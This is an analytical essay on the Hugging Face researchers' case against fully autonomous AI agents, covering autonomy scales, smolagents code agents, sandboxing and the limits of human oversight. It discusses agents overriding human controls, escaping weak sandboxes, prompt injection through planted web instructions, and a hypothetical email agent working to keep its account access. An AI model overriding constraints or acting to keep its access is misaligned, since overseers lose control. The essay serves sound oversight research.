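# Hugging Face's "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?" and the case against fully autonomous AI agents

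## What did the four Hugging Face authors publish, and why?

In early 2025 four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face argued that the more control people give an AI agent, the more risk it poses to them. They concluded that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, which they defined as systems that write and run their own code beyond limits a developer set in advance. They said that semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, may do enough good to outweigh their risks, depending on how autonomous they are, what tasks they can do and what sort of control people have.

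Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli first made the argument in a Hugging Face blog post, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025). About three weeks later, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) published the research version, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. An opinion piece in MIT Technology Review followed in March.

### What an AI agent is

A large language model (LLM) learns from a very large body of text to produce text, including program code, and by itself it does nothing else. In a plain chatbot, a person types a request, the model returns words, and the person decides what to do with them. An AI agent has the same kind of model inside a larger program that can act on the model's output. The program passes a goal to the LLM, carries out the step that the LLM's output specifies, such as a web search, feeds the result back, and repeats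 until the task is finished. In the Institute for Security and Technology's podcast interview *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Mitchell described an agent as essentially a chatbot that can take actions outside the chat window.

The example in the blog post is a person who asks for help to "write better blogposts". A chatbot might reply with advice. An ideal agent would break the request into steps, none of which the person spelled out. It would find writing on the web that resembles the person's earlier topics, create documents with outlines for new posts, and put some initial writing into each. (In the paper the request becomes one for help with a great paper for ICML, a machine learning conference. A footnote there assures readers that no agents helped to write this one.)

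This changes how developers make software. Mitchell explained in the interview that they previously had to account for every type of action a system might take by sorting the possible requests, deciding where each should go, and writing the code for each path. Now the model can supply more and more of that code. The four authors consider this a benefit, but also the source of the most worrying risks. If developers didn't have to foresee an action, they may well not have considered whether it was safe. That makes it more important to have human oversight, the ability of people to see what a system is doing and to stop or correct it.

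The authors describe five levels of autonomy, from a program in which the LLM only produces text to a fully autonomous agent.

### The authors and their employer

Hugging Face hosts AI models that anyone can download, run and adapt. In *Margaret Mitchell*, a TIME profile, Perrigo describes it as an open-source platform where independent researchers, not just the largest companies, can build and launch AI tools. The company also releases software for building agents, including the smolagents library.

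So the case against full autonomy came from a company with a stake in agents. The blog post has a section on Hugging Face's own agent tools, which the authors present as grounded in the values they discuss. In both the post and the paper, they thank Aymeric Roucher, the first author of the announcement that introduced smolagents. Mitchell said in a livestream, summarised in All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, that the same ethical thinking had influenced smolagents, and that the library comes with information on how to keep an agent secure and avoid ceding oversight. The four's connection to these tools is probably partly a conflict of interest and partly a source of first-hand knowledge. It also makes it harder to dismiss them as opponents of agents in general.

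Mitchell was the company's chief ethics scientist. She told the Institute for Security and Technology that she and Hugging Face created the role for a computer scientist who would also work to translate human values into what the company does and how it communicates. She had earlier worked at Microsoft Research and then at Google, where she founded and co-led the Ethical AI group. Perrigo recounts that Google fired her and Timnit Gebru in the fallout from a paper they had co-written. She is also known for her work on model cards, short documents that show users what a model is for, how well it works and which uses are out of scope.

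Ghosh was an applied policy researcher. Luccioni led the company's work on AI and climate, and the paper's entry on sustainability cites her research on AI models' energy use. She has since left, and Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune in May that she had launched the Sustainable AI Group with Boris Gamazaychikov, the former head of AI sustainability at Salesforce. Pistilli, a philosopher with a doctorate from the Sorbonne, was principal ethicist. She also oversaw the platform's content moderation policy, according to her Tech Policy Press author page (*Giada Pistilli*).

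### Why they took agents seriously

Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that when she first looked into agents, she thought they were "just hype". ChatGPT had been around for about two years, and the industry was due for something new and exciting. She said she came to see agents as a significant step forward, particularly for language models, because LLMs had become much more capable, above all at writing code. A system that can generate code can create actions that no person explicitly designed.

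She had also "naively" assumed that nobody would let a system run untrusted code without human oversight. She expected that even if caution did not prevent this, the market would, because customers would not want software that breaks. By her account, some organisations did it anyway, without any demand for it. To show what a small piece of code can do, she described once running a delete command one directory higher than she intended and losing three months of work.

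This is one author's recollection from several months later, and the other three may have had different reasons. It does fit the emphasis of what they wrote together, where they argue that a model must not be allowed to both write and run its own code.

### From blog post to paper to opinion piece

The post of 13 January 2025 is mostly an overview of AI agents. The authors describe how agents differ, such as in how many kinds of task they can do and how much they do without being asked. They then go through 16 "values", qualities that researchers and companies cite as reasons to build agents, and set out potential benefits and risks under most of them. The recommendation against full autonomy is a single sentence in the introduction.

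That recommendation became the title of the paper, which they posted on 4 February 2025 and last revised on 20 October 2025. Thirteen of the paper's 14 values kept their earlier names: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. The authors recast "interoperability", the ability to work with other systems, as "flexibility", and kept its example of an agent that could drain a bank account it had access to. They dropped "speed" as a separate value, though its main point reappears under efficiency. They also dropped "scientific progress", where they had noted a debate over whether agents are a fundamental step forward or a new label for old techniques.

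The paper also has a method section, which the post lacks. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what benefits and harms they bring. Their sources included industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They identified recurring selling points, listed the values for which the literature described benefits, risks or both, and then asked how greater autonomy affects each value. They analyzed documents but ran no agents and measured no rates of harm, so the finding that their analysis "reveals", that risk rises with autonomy, is the conclusion of a structured argument.

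Mitchell and colleagues found that existing definitions of "AI agent" differ on whether they centre on the person, the computer system or the workflow, and often leave it unclear which systems they cover. An appendix collects examples from 1994 onwards. To harmonise these, the authors define AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". In a non-deterministic environment, such as the web, the same action does not always lead to the same result, so a fixed script will not work. The January post uses nearly the same words to describe what was new about recent systems.

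The definition is loose in some respects. It mentions neither LLMs nor autonomy, and it fits poorly with the lowest level of the authors' own scale, where a program only prints an LLM's output and makes no plans. All Tech Is Human mistakenly gives it as the authors' definition of *fully autonomous* agents. On that reading, the paper would oppose nearly every agent on the market, including those its authors consider potentially worth their risks.

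Mitchell and colleagues explain in a short passage on philosophy why they write about "autonomy" and not "agency". Philosophers commonly understand agency in terms of intentional action, which they explain by an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons. AI systems are not known to have such mental states. Mitchell and colleagues infer that there is no shared philosophical case for "agency" in machines to weigh against the added risk.

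They also answer two opposing views. Scholars and marketers often treat all agents alike, without gradations. Others support building fully autonomous systems, whether to understand human intelligence better, to counterbalance human error, or because artificial general intelligence (AGI), if achieved, would be fully autonomous. They reply that even AGI should not have full autonomy. The paper closes with a warning drawn from nuclear false alarms.

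The authors' position changed slightly between the January post and the paper. In the post, they wrote that agents able to write and execute their own code "will be endowed with the ability to override all human control". In the paper, they wrote more cautiously that complete freedom to create and run code "enables the potential" to override it. But they were firmer about the benefits, concluding in the paper that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit", a judgement that the post does not contain.

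Between the paper and the opinion piece, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released Manus, an agent it promoted as fully autonomous. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human that Manus was an example of what she had been worried about.

MIT Technology Review published the opinion piece on 24 March 2025, bringing the argument to readers outside the field. As in January, the central claim was that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people cede. The authors warned about agents that control several sources of information at once. Two months later, Mitchell explained that worry in more detail for the Institute for Security and Technology. She said some people already used agents to summarise their email, and others used them to write and publish social media posts. An agent that did both could publish what a friend had written in confidence, and could add invented details close enough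 to the truth to seem plausible.

### What they asked for

The blog post ends with six points about what should come next:

1. Researchers should design rigorous ways to evaluate agents. The dimensions on which agents vary could inform automated benchmarks, and the list of values could inform tests of how agents work among people.
2. The effects of agents on individuals, organisations, the economy and the environment need tracking, and the findings should inform how developers take agents further "(or not)".
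3. Ripple effects need study too. When one user's agent acts on the output of another user's agent, it is unclear how well either will still serve its user's goals.
4. People should be able to tell when they are dealing with an agent and how autonomous it is. The authors think a simple notice is too weak, because users who know they are talking to a machine may still place unwarranted trust in it. They want cues that persist through the whole interaction and honest statements of what the agent can and cannot do.
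5. Open-source development can act as a counterweight to the concentration of agent development in a few powerful organisations.
6. Developers will probably build more "agentic" base models, which learn to perform actions together with learning to model text and images.

The authors state outright that the sixth is something they foresee and not something they recommend.

Mitchell and colleagues replaced this list with three proposals. They want developers and users to adopt clear distinctions between levels of autonomy, so that people know what a system can do and what its risks are. They call for technical and policy controls, including reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on its operation. They also ask for new methods to verify that an agent stays within its intended limits and cannot override constraints people set.

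Most of the January list is about gathering and sharing information, while two of the paper's three proposals are about keeping control of a system that is already running. But neither list proposes a ban or names a body that would stop anyone from building a fully autonomous agent.

Asked in the podcast interview how to reduce the risks, Mitchell distinguished what she wanted from what she expected. She said of fully autonomous systems deployed without human constraints, "I do think that will happen." She described the work as a call to action, and preferred to talk about shifting attention to guardrails, security and privacy rather than slowing things down. She thought techniques such as secure sandboxes, which limit what running code can reach, were useful but far from enough, and wanted much more of that kind of technology before anyone made agents more autonomous.

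## How do the five levels of autonomy work, and where does full autonomy begin?

The code patterns and the division of control in the table below come from Hugging Face's January post. The patterns are Python-style sketches, not working software. The post does not specify who decides "how" for the simple processor, the router or the fully autonomous agent, so those three entries are inferred from the code.

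| Level | Code pattern | Who decides what can be done? | When? | How? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Developer | Model | Developer |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Developer | Developer | Model |
| Multi-step agent | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Developer sets the high-level functions; model picks among them | Model | Model |
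| Fully autonomous agent | `create_and_run_code(user_request)` | Model, although the developer still defines some high-level functions | Model | Model |

### One request at five levels

Suppose someone wants help with sorting email and drafting replies.

With a simple processor, the developer writes a program that sends each message to the LLM with a fixed instruction, such as to suggest a folder and a reply, and prints the response. The person then decides whether to move the message and copy the reply. The program does the same thing whatever the model writes.

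In a router, the LLM's output only determines which of the branches written by the developer runs. One branch might file a message under newsletters, and another might open a draft with a standard acknowledgement. The developer could test both in advance, and the worst result of a wrong output is that a friend's letter gets filed under newsletters.

For a tool call, the developer writes a set of functions, say `move_message` and `save_draft`. The model's output names one of them and fills in its inputs, such as the folder or the text of the draft. The program makes the call at a point the developer fixed, perhaps once for every new message. If the developer wrote no function for sending mail, the model can't send any.

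A multi-step agent uses the same functions in a loop. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a guide for users of its smolagents library, shows this loop in a few lines. The program records every action and its result for the model to use. The email agent might look up an earlier conversation, find that a meeting has moved, draft a reply with the new time, and then correct a draft it already saved. The developer still knows every function the agent can use, but not how many steps it will take or in what order.

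At the top level, the model writes a program for the job and the computer runs it. The agent doesn't need a `save_draft` function, because the model can write one, and it can also write functions that send or delete mail. Whether such code would work depends on its access to the account's password, the network, and the files on the computer. The one-line pattern doesn't mention this access, and that omission causes much of the trouble with the definition of full autonomy.

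Between the router and tool call levels, the model gains one kind of control and loses another. A router lets the model determine when each function runs. At the tool call level, the developer controls the timing, while the model chooses the function and its inputs. The ranking therefore assumes that choosing functions and inputs gives the model more control than choosing when they run. That seems right in most cases, since a model that can fill a draft with any text can produce far more outcomes than one that picks between two branches.

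### What the ethics authors changed

The authors adapted their scale from one colleagues had made for a different purpose. In December 2024, Roucher, Noyan and Wolf introduced smolagents, a library for building LLM-powered agents, on the Hugging Face blog. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Smolagents is a Simple Library to Build LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), the company wanted it to be simple and work with any LLM.

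The announcement had its own five-row table, which Staron, a professor of software engineering, reproduced in his blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…*. He treated the levels as things to try. He had "definitely done level one and two", and he recommended the library as an easy way to reach level three.

The first four rows are nearly the same in both tables, but the fifth differs. In the December table, it was "Multi-Agent", a set-up in which one agentic workflow can start another, and it shared the maximum of three stars with the multi-step agent. "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?" moves multi-agent systems into the caption, as a way of combining systems. Its fifth row is a model that writes and runs new code, which it gives a fourth star and calls a fully autonomous agent.

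The ethics authors also added the column on who is in control. The engineers had described what an LLM's output does to a program, and the new column shows what that leaves to the developer. It uses icons of a person and a computer, with the person alone in the first two rows and the computer alone in the last. The column turns a list of software designs into a scale of how much control people give up, which the ethics authors needed for their argument about risk. But it covers only the developer and the system, while their thesis is about the control that a *user* cedes.

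The December table had no row for code, although writing actions in code was one of the library's main attractions. The engineers later added one. In the version in *What are agents?*, "Code Agents" and multi-agent systems both have the top rating of three stars, and the multi-step agent has dropped to two. The company's engineers and its ethicists therefore both rank code at the top. The engineers feature code agents prominently in their library, whereas the ethicists call them fully autonomous and recommend that nobody develop them, at least if their table is the definition.

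The engineers do not recommend agents for everything. Their example is a website for surfing trips whose customers want either information or a conversation with the sales team. The engineers advise writing ordinary code for both cases, because the result is completely reliable. An agent becomes useful when a customer has forgotten a passport, may arrive two days late, and asks about surfing on Tuesday with cancellation insurance.

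### Is a code agent fully autonomous?

The library contains two kinds of agent. `ToolCallingAgent` uses the method common across the industry, in which the model writes a short structured text naming a tool and its inputs, and the program makes the call. With `CodeAgent`, the model writes a snippet of Python at each step, which the library runs. Hugging Face's overview of the library, *smolagents*, distinguishes this from "agents being used to write code", because the agent uses the code to act rather than delivering it to the user. A tool-calling agent might request drafts one at a time, while a code agent can go through the whole inbox in a single snippet and reuse what it found in one message when it answers another. The developers prefer code for this reason, and because LLMs have already trained on plenty of good examples of it.

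Every `CodeAgent` is fully autonomous by the table in "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?", whatever its task. The first example in the library's overview is an agent with no tools that writes Python to add up the numbers from 1 to 10. It gets four stars because the model writes new code and the program runs it. An agent that reads and answers someone's email through a series of tool calls gets three.

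The authors qualify this in their prose. The January post warned about agents that write and run code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer", and the paper uses the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". A `CodeAgent` has constraints of this kind from the start. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that the agent runs the model's code on the user's own computer by default, but through a purpose-built interpreter, a program that carries out the code one operation at a time. The code can import only packages on an approved list. The interpreter rejects any operation its developers did not define and caps the number of operations so that an endless loop can't tie up the machine.

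The default `CodeAgent` is therefore fully autonomous according to the table but arguably not according to the text. Mitchell and colleagues use both meanings of "fully autonomous" in the paper, so preferring the text to the table doesn't settle the question. In their entry on security, they write that developers control the code an agent can access at the first four levels, then describe a fully autonomous agent simply as one that can create and execute new code.

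The version with constraints leaves unclear whether the constraints have to work or only have to exist. Hugging Face's developers report that they have never seen an agent damage a user's system through their interpreter, but they acknowledge that it isn't completely secure. If a user approves Pillow, a harmless package for processing images, an agent could fill up the disk by saving thousands of pictures without breaking any rules. The developers also list several causes of harmful code, including mistakes by the LLM and instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page. For real security, they advise running the code in a sandbox, isolated from the user's own environment. The sandbox can be a Docker container, which can run on the same computer, or a remote machine from a provider such as E2B. With the basic E2B set-up, the user's program still calls the model, but it sends the generated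 code to the sandbox and gets back only the output. Even so, the developers tell users that "no solution will be 100% safe".

Changing one setting moves a `CodeAgent` in Hugging Face's smolagents library from the user's computer to a remote sandbox. *Python code executors*, a technical reference for the library, calls the choice of where and how the code runs critical for security. Code agents remained the library's central feature in 2026, and Roucher (2026) lists five ways to sandbox them in *smolagents 1.25.0*, the release notes from that May. The table of autonomy levels in "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?" has no column for where or how code runs, so sandboxing an agent can greatly affect its risk without changing its level.

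In May 2025, Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that the top level "also has a spectrum". An agent that writes and executes its own code is fully autonomous, but it can still work inside a sandbox. The riskiest case is an agent with no secure environment and no explicit functions it must keep to, because people have then removed every constraint on what it can do.

Mitchell described sandboxes as the state of the art, but "not bulletproof". They let the person who deploys an agent choose which code libraries it can use and what it can access. But LLMs sometimes write code that relies on a method that doesn't exist in a package. Mitchell said hackers were creating those missing methods, which gives them a back door into the code even within a secure environment. Her caution looks justified after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Mollick (2026) recounts in *Agency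 and Agents* that the intrusion involved agents OpenAI had meant to keep in sandboxes.

Mitchell's clarification helps more with the risk than with the term "fully autonomous." She follows the table on which agents count as fully autonomous, and the text on which are the most dangerous. Under her usage, the paper's title recommends against developing even a sandboxed `CodeAgent`, which her own employer maintains. The paper was more likely meant to oppose agents whose code runs without effective limits. That position is easier to defend, but it gives up the sharp line between the fourth and fifth levels, since an agent's level would then depend on how good its limits are. The mistaken definition from All Tech Is Human would put the line even lower.

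### Other places to draw the line

Two other publications from 2025 have different boundaries, because their authors measured different things.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay with five levels named after the user's role:

1. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
2. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
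3. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent leads, and may have no way to take over directly.
4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it can't get past an obstacle, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
5. An *observer* can watch the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

Only the fifth level is full autonomy. "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?" says the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a sandbox or simulation that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

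The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and from the environment it works in. A developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by requiring it to consult its user before each action. An agent that can use only a calculator is highly autonomous if it works through many calculations in the background without supervision. The essay uses "agency" for what an agent has the means to do, and cites Mitchell and colleagues as an example of earlier work that treats agency and autonomy as the same thing.

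The criticism is partly justified. Mitchell and colleagues object to attributing agency to machines, yet they call the steps of their scale "agentic levels". Much of what they rank is what the essay calls agency, the range of actions open to the model, rather than how far the agent works without its user.

A reviewer can place a system on the Hugging Face scale largely by reading its code. The Knight essay accepts code inspection as a preliminary step, but argues that it misses how the agent and its user interact. It proposes giving the agent a set of tasks with a user on standby, first with no help and then with more in each round, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. This test is hard to reconcile with the essay's main claim, because a more capable agent will generally need less help and so be rated more autonomous.

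*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, reaches nearly the same conclusion as the Hugging Face authors but sets a much higher bar for full autonomy. It takes its three levels from a model that Zeigler published in 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives set for it, one at the second can adapt to changes in its environment, and one at the third can develop its own objectives. The paper defines fully autonomous AI as a third-level system without responsible human oversight. Adewumi and colleagues preferred this model to a six-level scale for self-driving vehicles, which does not capture the possibility that a system sets its own objectives.

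They give 12 arguments for their position and reply to six counterarguments. Like Hugging Face, they stress that they oppose only full autonomy. But they don't treat everything below the top level as safe. They think autonomous weapons at the second level pose an existential threat if there is no responsible human oversight.

The boundary that Adewumi and colleagues draw isn't precise either. Any agent that breaks "sort my email" into steps gives itself small goals, and the Hugging Face authors describe many modern agents as designed to "develop relevant goals". But Adewumi and colleagues seem to mean a system that replaces the objective people gave it. An email agent would cross that line if, for example, it began working to keep its access to the account.

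An email agent that acts only by writing code, and needs its user to review and approve each snippet before it runs, is classified differently under different scales. It is fully autonomous under the Hugging Face table because the model writes new code and the system executes it. It arguably isn't under the accompanying text, since a person can refuse every action. Its autonomy is low on the Knight scale, below the "approver" level, where the agent asks about only some of its actions. Adewumi and colleagues would put it at the first or second level because the user set the objective.

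Suppose another email agent has ten fixed functions, one of which sends messages. It runs in a loop for a month, and its user can only read a log and switch it off. On the Hugging Face scale, this is a multi-step agent, one level below the first agent and therefore semi-autonomous. On the Knight scale, it is fully autonomous. Adewumi and colleagues would again place it no higher than the second level, as long as it keeps to the task.

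Most people would probably rather have the first agent in their inbox. The Hugging Face table ranks the two the wrong way round for that purpose because it leaves out whether anyone checks an action before it happens. Approval can be a weak safeguard, though. The Knight essay raises the concern that disengaged users will approve whatever an agent proposes. It also judges the risks of an agent that can earn money on its own to be similar to those of one that can do so once a user gives a simple approval.

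## Does the argument against full autonomy hold?

For each of their 14 values, Mitchell and colleagues judged how benefits and risks change as an agent moves up the five levels. This method can show which harms are plausible and why, but not how likely or how large they are.

### How the 14 values fare

The authors use three ratings, and a value can have more than one:

- Some risks come with the base model, the LLM inside the agent, so they exist at every level. An LLM produces false statements whatever program surrounds it.
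- Autonomy amplifies some risks. An agent that controls several accounts can spread a false statement across all of them.
- For some values, benefit and risk can rise together. A more autonomous agent may find new ways to cut emissions, or it may just use more energy.

| | Autonomy amplifies the risk | Benefit and risk can rise together |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk also comes with the base model** | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | Equity, sustainability |
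| **No rating for the base model** | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |

The authors therefore think autonomy makes things worse for nine values and could go either way for five. Some of these ratings are shaky. The main text rates humanlikeness as a risk that grows with autonomy, but an appendix says it may or may not. For equity, the main text says the risk may or may not grow, and the appendix says it does. The authors justify the humanlikeness rating by saying that even the simplest agent can seem uncannily human. This shows that the risk comes with the model, but doesn't show that it grows with autonomy.

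### Safety, security, privacy and assistiveness

"AI Agents Are Here. What Now?" puts safety first because safety failures can affect human life and lead to other harms. The paper warns that steps that look safe individually could combine into something dangerous. An agent that works through a computer's screen and mouse can do whatever its user can, such as delete files or buy things with a stored card, without setting off any warning. People write guardrails for the problems they foresee, but the agent can keep producing new processes that those guardrails don't cover. The paper considers this a severe risk when the guardrails protect lives, as with an autonomous surgeon or a missile system.

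Hugging Face's researchers see a jump in security risk between the fourth and fifth levels of autonomy. Up to the fourth, developers can block an agent from communicating with third parties. At the fifth, an agent writes its own code and could open a breach that no developer foresaw. Attackers could also hijack an agent at any level to steal data or reach connected systems.

AI agents create a privacy problem because they need personal information to be useful. To arrange someone's day, an agent needs to know where they are going and whom they are meeting, and it may also need their contacts and calendar. Much of that information is about other people, who never agreed to share it.

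Assistiveness is more mixed. "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?" argues that agents should supplement people, for example by helping a blind person navigate busy stairs. But the same abilities can replace workers and widen the divide between those who build the technology and those whose data went into it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist and Nobel laureate, makes a similar distinction in a comment quoted in MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI agents are not your coworkers*. He calls marketing agents as replacements for humans "a losing proposition" and thinks developers should optimise them to improve what people can do.

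Misplaced trust makes all of this worse. Hugging Face's January post describes a "snowball effect", in which trust in an unsafe system leads to further harms. People are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right. They then give it more of their data and check it less, so when it fails, it exposes more private information and people take longer to notice.

This is a plausible account of how harms spread, but it means the ratings overlap. "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?" explains the growing risk from trust by the risks under seven other values, including safety and privacy. The nine values with rising risk therefore provide fewer than nine independent reasons to fear autonomy.

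### The argument in steps

The authors don't set out their argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people cede to it.
2. The more control people cede, the greater the risk to them.
3. An agent that is free to write and run its own code could override all human control.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this.
5. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

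The claim that autonomy means giving up control is nearly true by definition, since the authors define their levels by who controls what. The weakness is that the levels leave out whether a user approves each action, as the email agents in the previous section showed.

Other things being equal, risk probably does rise as people cede more control to an agent. But the paper's appendix, which describes every value at every level of autonomy, is much too confident. It describes a fully autonomous agent as acting on entirely fictional scenarios "without possibility of verification or correction". Under the paper's own table, the small code agent that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 is fully autonomous, and anyone can check that the answer is 55.

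The appendix also undermines the line between the fourth and fifth levels. It describes the interaction risks of multi-step agents as "impossible to predict or prevent", yet the paper counts these among the semi-autonomous agents that may be worth their risks. If the description is right, the line is at least one level too high. If it is exaggerated, the paper may have exaggerated the risks of full autonomy too.

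Mitchell's example of an agent that reads private email and posts on social media doesn't depend on full autonomy. The agent needs only two functions to publish a friend's secret, and a developer could write both. Even a simple processor could publish it if the developer had the program summarise each message and post the result. Another of her examples, from the Institute for Security and Technology interview, also doesn't require any agent to write code. Several agents manage traffic, and one limits the flow of cars through an area to protect children or wildlife. If that agent controls the traffic lights during a wildfire, it could trap people who need to escape.

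Both examples are dangerous because of what the agent can access, which is the inbox and the public account in one case and the traffic lights in the other. The level of autonomy still matters, because a developer who wrote every function can see that an agent is able to publish and remove that ability. If the agent writes its own functions, the developer has to block every route to the account. But an agent with few abilities and a lot of access can easily be more dangerous than one that writes its own functions but has no access to anything.

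Being able to run code doesn't by itself let an agent get past limits set outside its program. If a machine has no network connection, an agent running on it can't send an email, whatever code it writes. A firewall can also block a fully autonomous agent, the fifth level, from communicating with third parties, just as a developer's code can at the first four levels.

An agent can get past such limits only if it finds a flaw in them or someone has set them up badly. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed that neither is far-fetched, so the paper's cautious wording on this point is reasonable, though the January post's was too strong. The size of the danger depends on how good the model is at finding flaws, which the paper's scale doesn't measure.

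The weakest step in the argument is the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Mitchell and colleagues make this claim in their conclusion, but their appendix lists benefits of full autonomy under six values, including "complete automation of complex processes" and potential breakthroughs on sustainability. They may mean that no benefit clearly outweighs the risks, or that people could get the same benefits from semi-autonomous agents. Either would be a sensible position, but Mitchell and colleagues don't make the comparison it requires.

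The argument supports a rule against deploying fully autonomous agents without effective outside limits much better than it supports a rule against developing them. Even if such agents are too dangerous to release, people might have good reason to build them under controlled conditions. Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that she wanted "AI agent arenas", where agents could interact but do nothing outside. The paper also calls for ways to verify that agents can't override human constraints, and it's hard to see how researchers could test that properly without an agent that writes its own code and tries to override them. Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar verdict but avoid some of this difficulty by making the lack of responsible human oversight part of their definition of full autonomy.

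### The false alarm of 1980

Mitchell and colleagues close with a historical example to argue for keeping people in control. In 1980, they write, computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the error came to light only when people compared different warning systems.

The paper's footnote cites a UPI article (2019) that is mainly about a different false alarm, on 9 November 1979, when a simulated attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. The article has one sentence on 1980. The paper's description does fit the alarm of 3 June 1980, so the history is right but the citation is wrong. The two alarms are easy to confuse, and writers disagree about when an aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 2,200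 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, describes what happened on 3 June. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, the display showed 2,020 missiles. The alert ended after about half an hour.

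Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), traced the error to a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

Staff concluded within minutes that the data was false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures. This is good evidence for human cross-checking, but the checking depended on independent sources and a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate sensor data from January 1979 through June 1980. Someone supervising an AI agent often has little evidence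 beyond the agent's own record of what it did.

The case is a weak analogy for autonomous agents. The chip corrupted a message but did no planning, and the warning system couldn't launch an attack. UPI reported that the military's wider computer network had authority to order preparations for war by itself, but the senators found that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning. The closest parallel is probably Perimeter, a Soviet system that the National Security Archive describes as capable of a semi-automatic nuclear strike under specified conditions, with only a few people involved.

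Hugging Face also draws the lesson from NORAD's false alarm that "even well-engineered autonomous systems can make catastrophic errors from trivial causes". But NORAD's system was hardly well engineered. In GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, US government auditors blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers. Nor was the result catastrophic, and Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. However, Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarm might have ended worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

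### Can people oversee agents well enough?

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms make people ignore a real one. Users who must approve an agent's actions face much the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times.

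Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports from Anthropic's data that users approved 93% of requests. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests may have been fine. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking every step to watching for problems, which works only if they can recognise them.

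Some direct evidence suggests that they often can't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave it tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Person and agent together got the aquarium task wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

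The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with so few participants, but the results suggest that a clearer record does not necessarily improve oversight.

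Oversight may also get harder with time if people who delegate tasks get less practice at using their own judgement. Michael Schrage, quoted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, argues that each time people delegate a task, they choose which forms of judgement to keep practising.

If people are poor overseers, a semi-autonomous agent is less safe than the paper implies, and the gap between it and a fully autonomous one is smaller. But that is not a good reason to remove people altogether. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users often changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was working, so even a much better agent would still need to consult them. It is more sensible to make oversight depend less on people's attention. Capping an agent's spending or withholding a password from it works just as well when the user is tired, and people are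 more likely to read approval requests if they receive them only for a few consequential actions.

### Would general intelligence need full autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control even over AGI, which its supporters hope could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They also object to treating all agents alike, because distinguishing levels of autonomy lets people single out the most dangerous level.

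They could have addressed stronger counterarguments. One of their sources for the view that strong AI might counterbalance human irrationality is a newspaper interview with Alex Garland about his film *Ex Machina*. They don't address the ordinary commercial argument that supervision takes time and money, and that an agent that needs it constantly may not be worth having.

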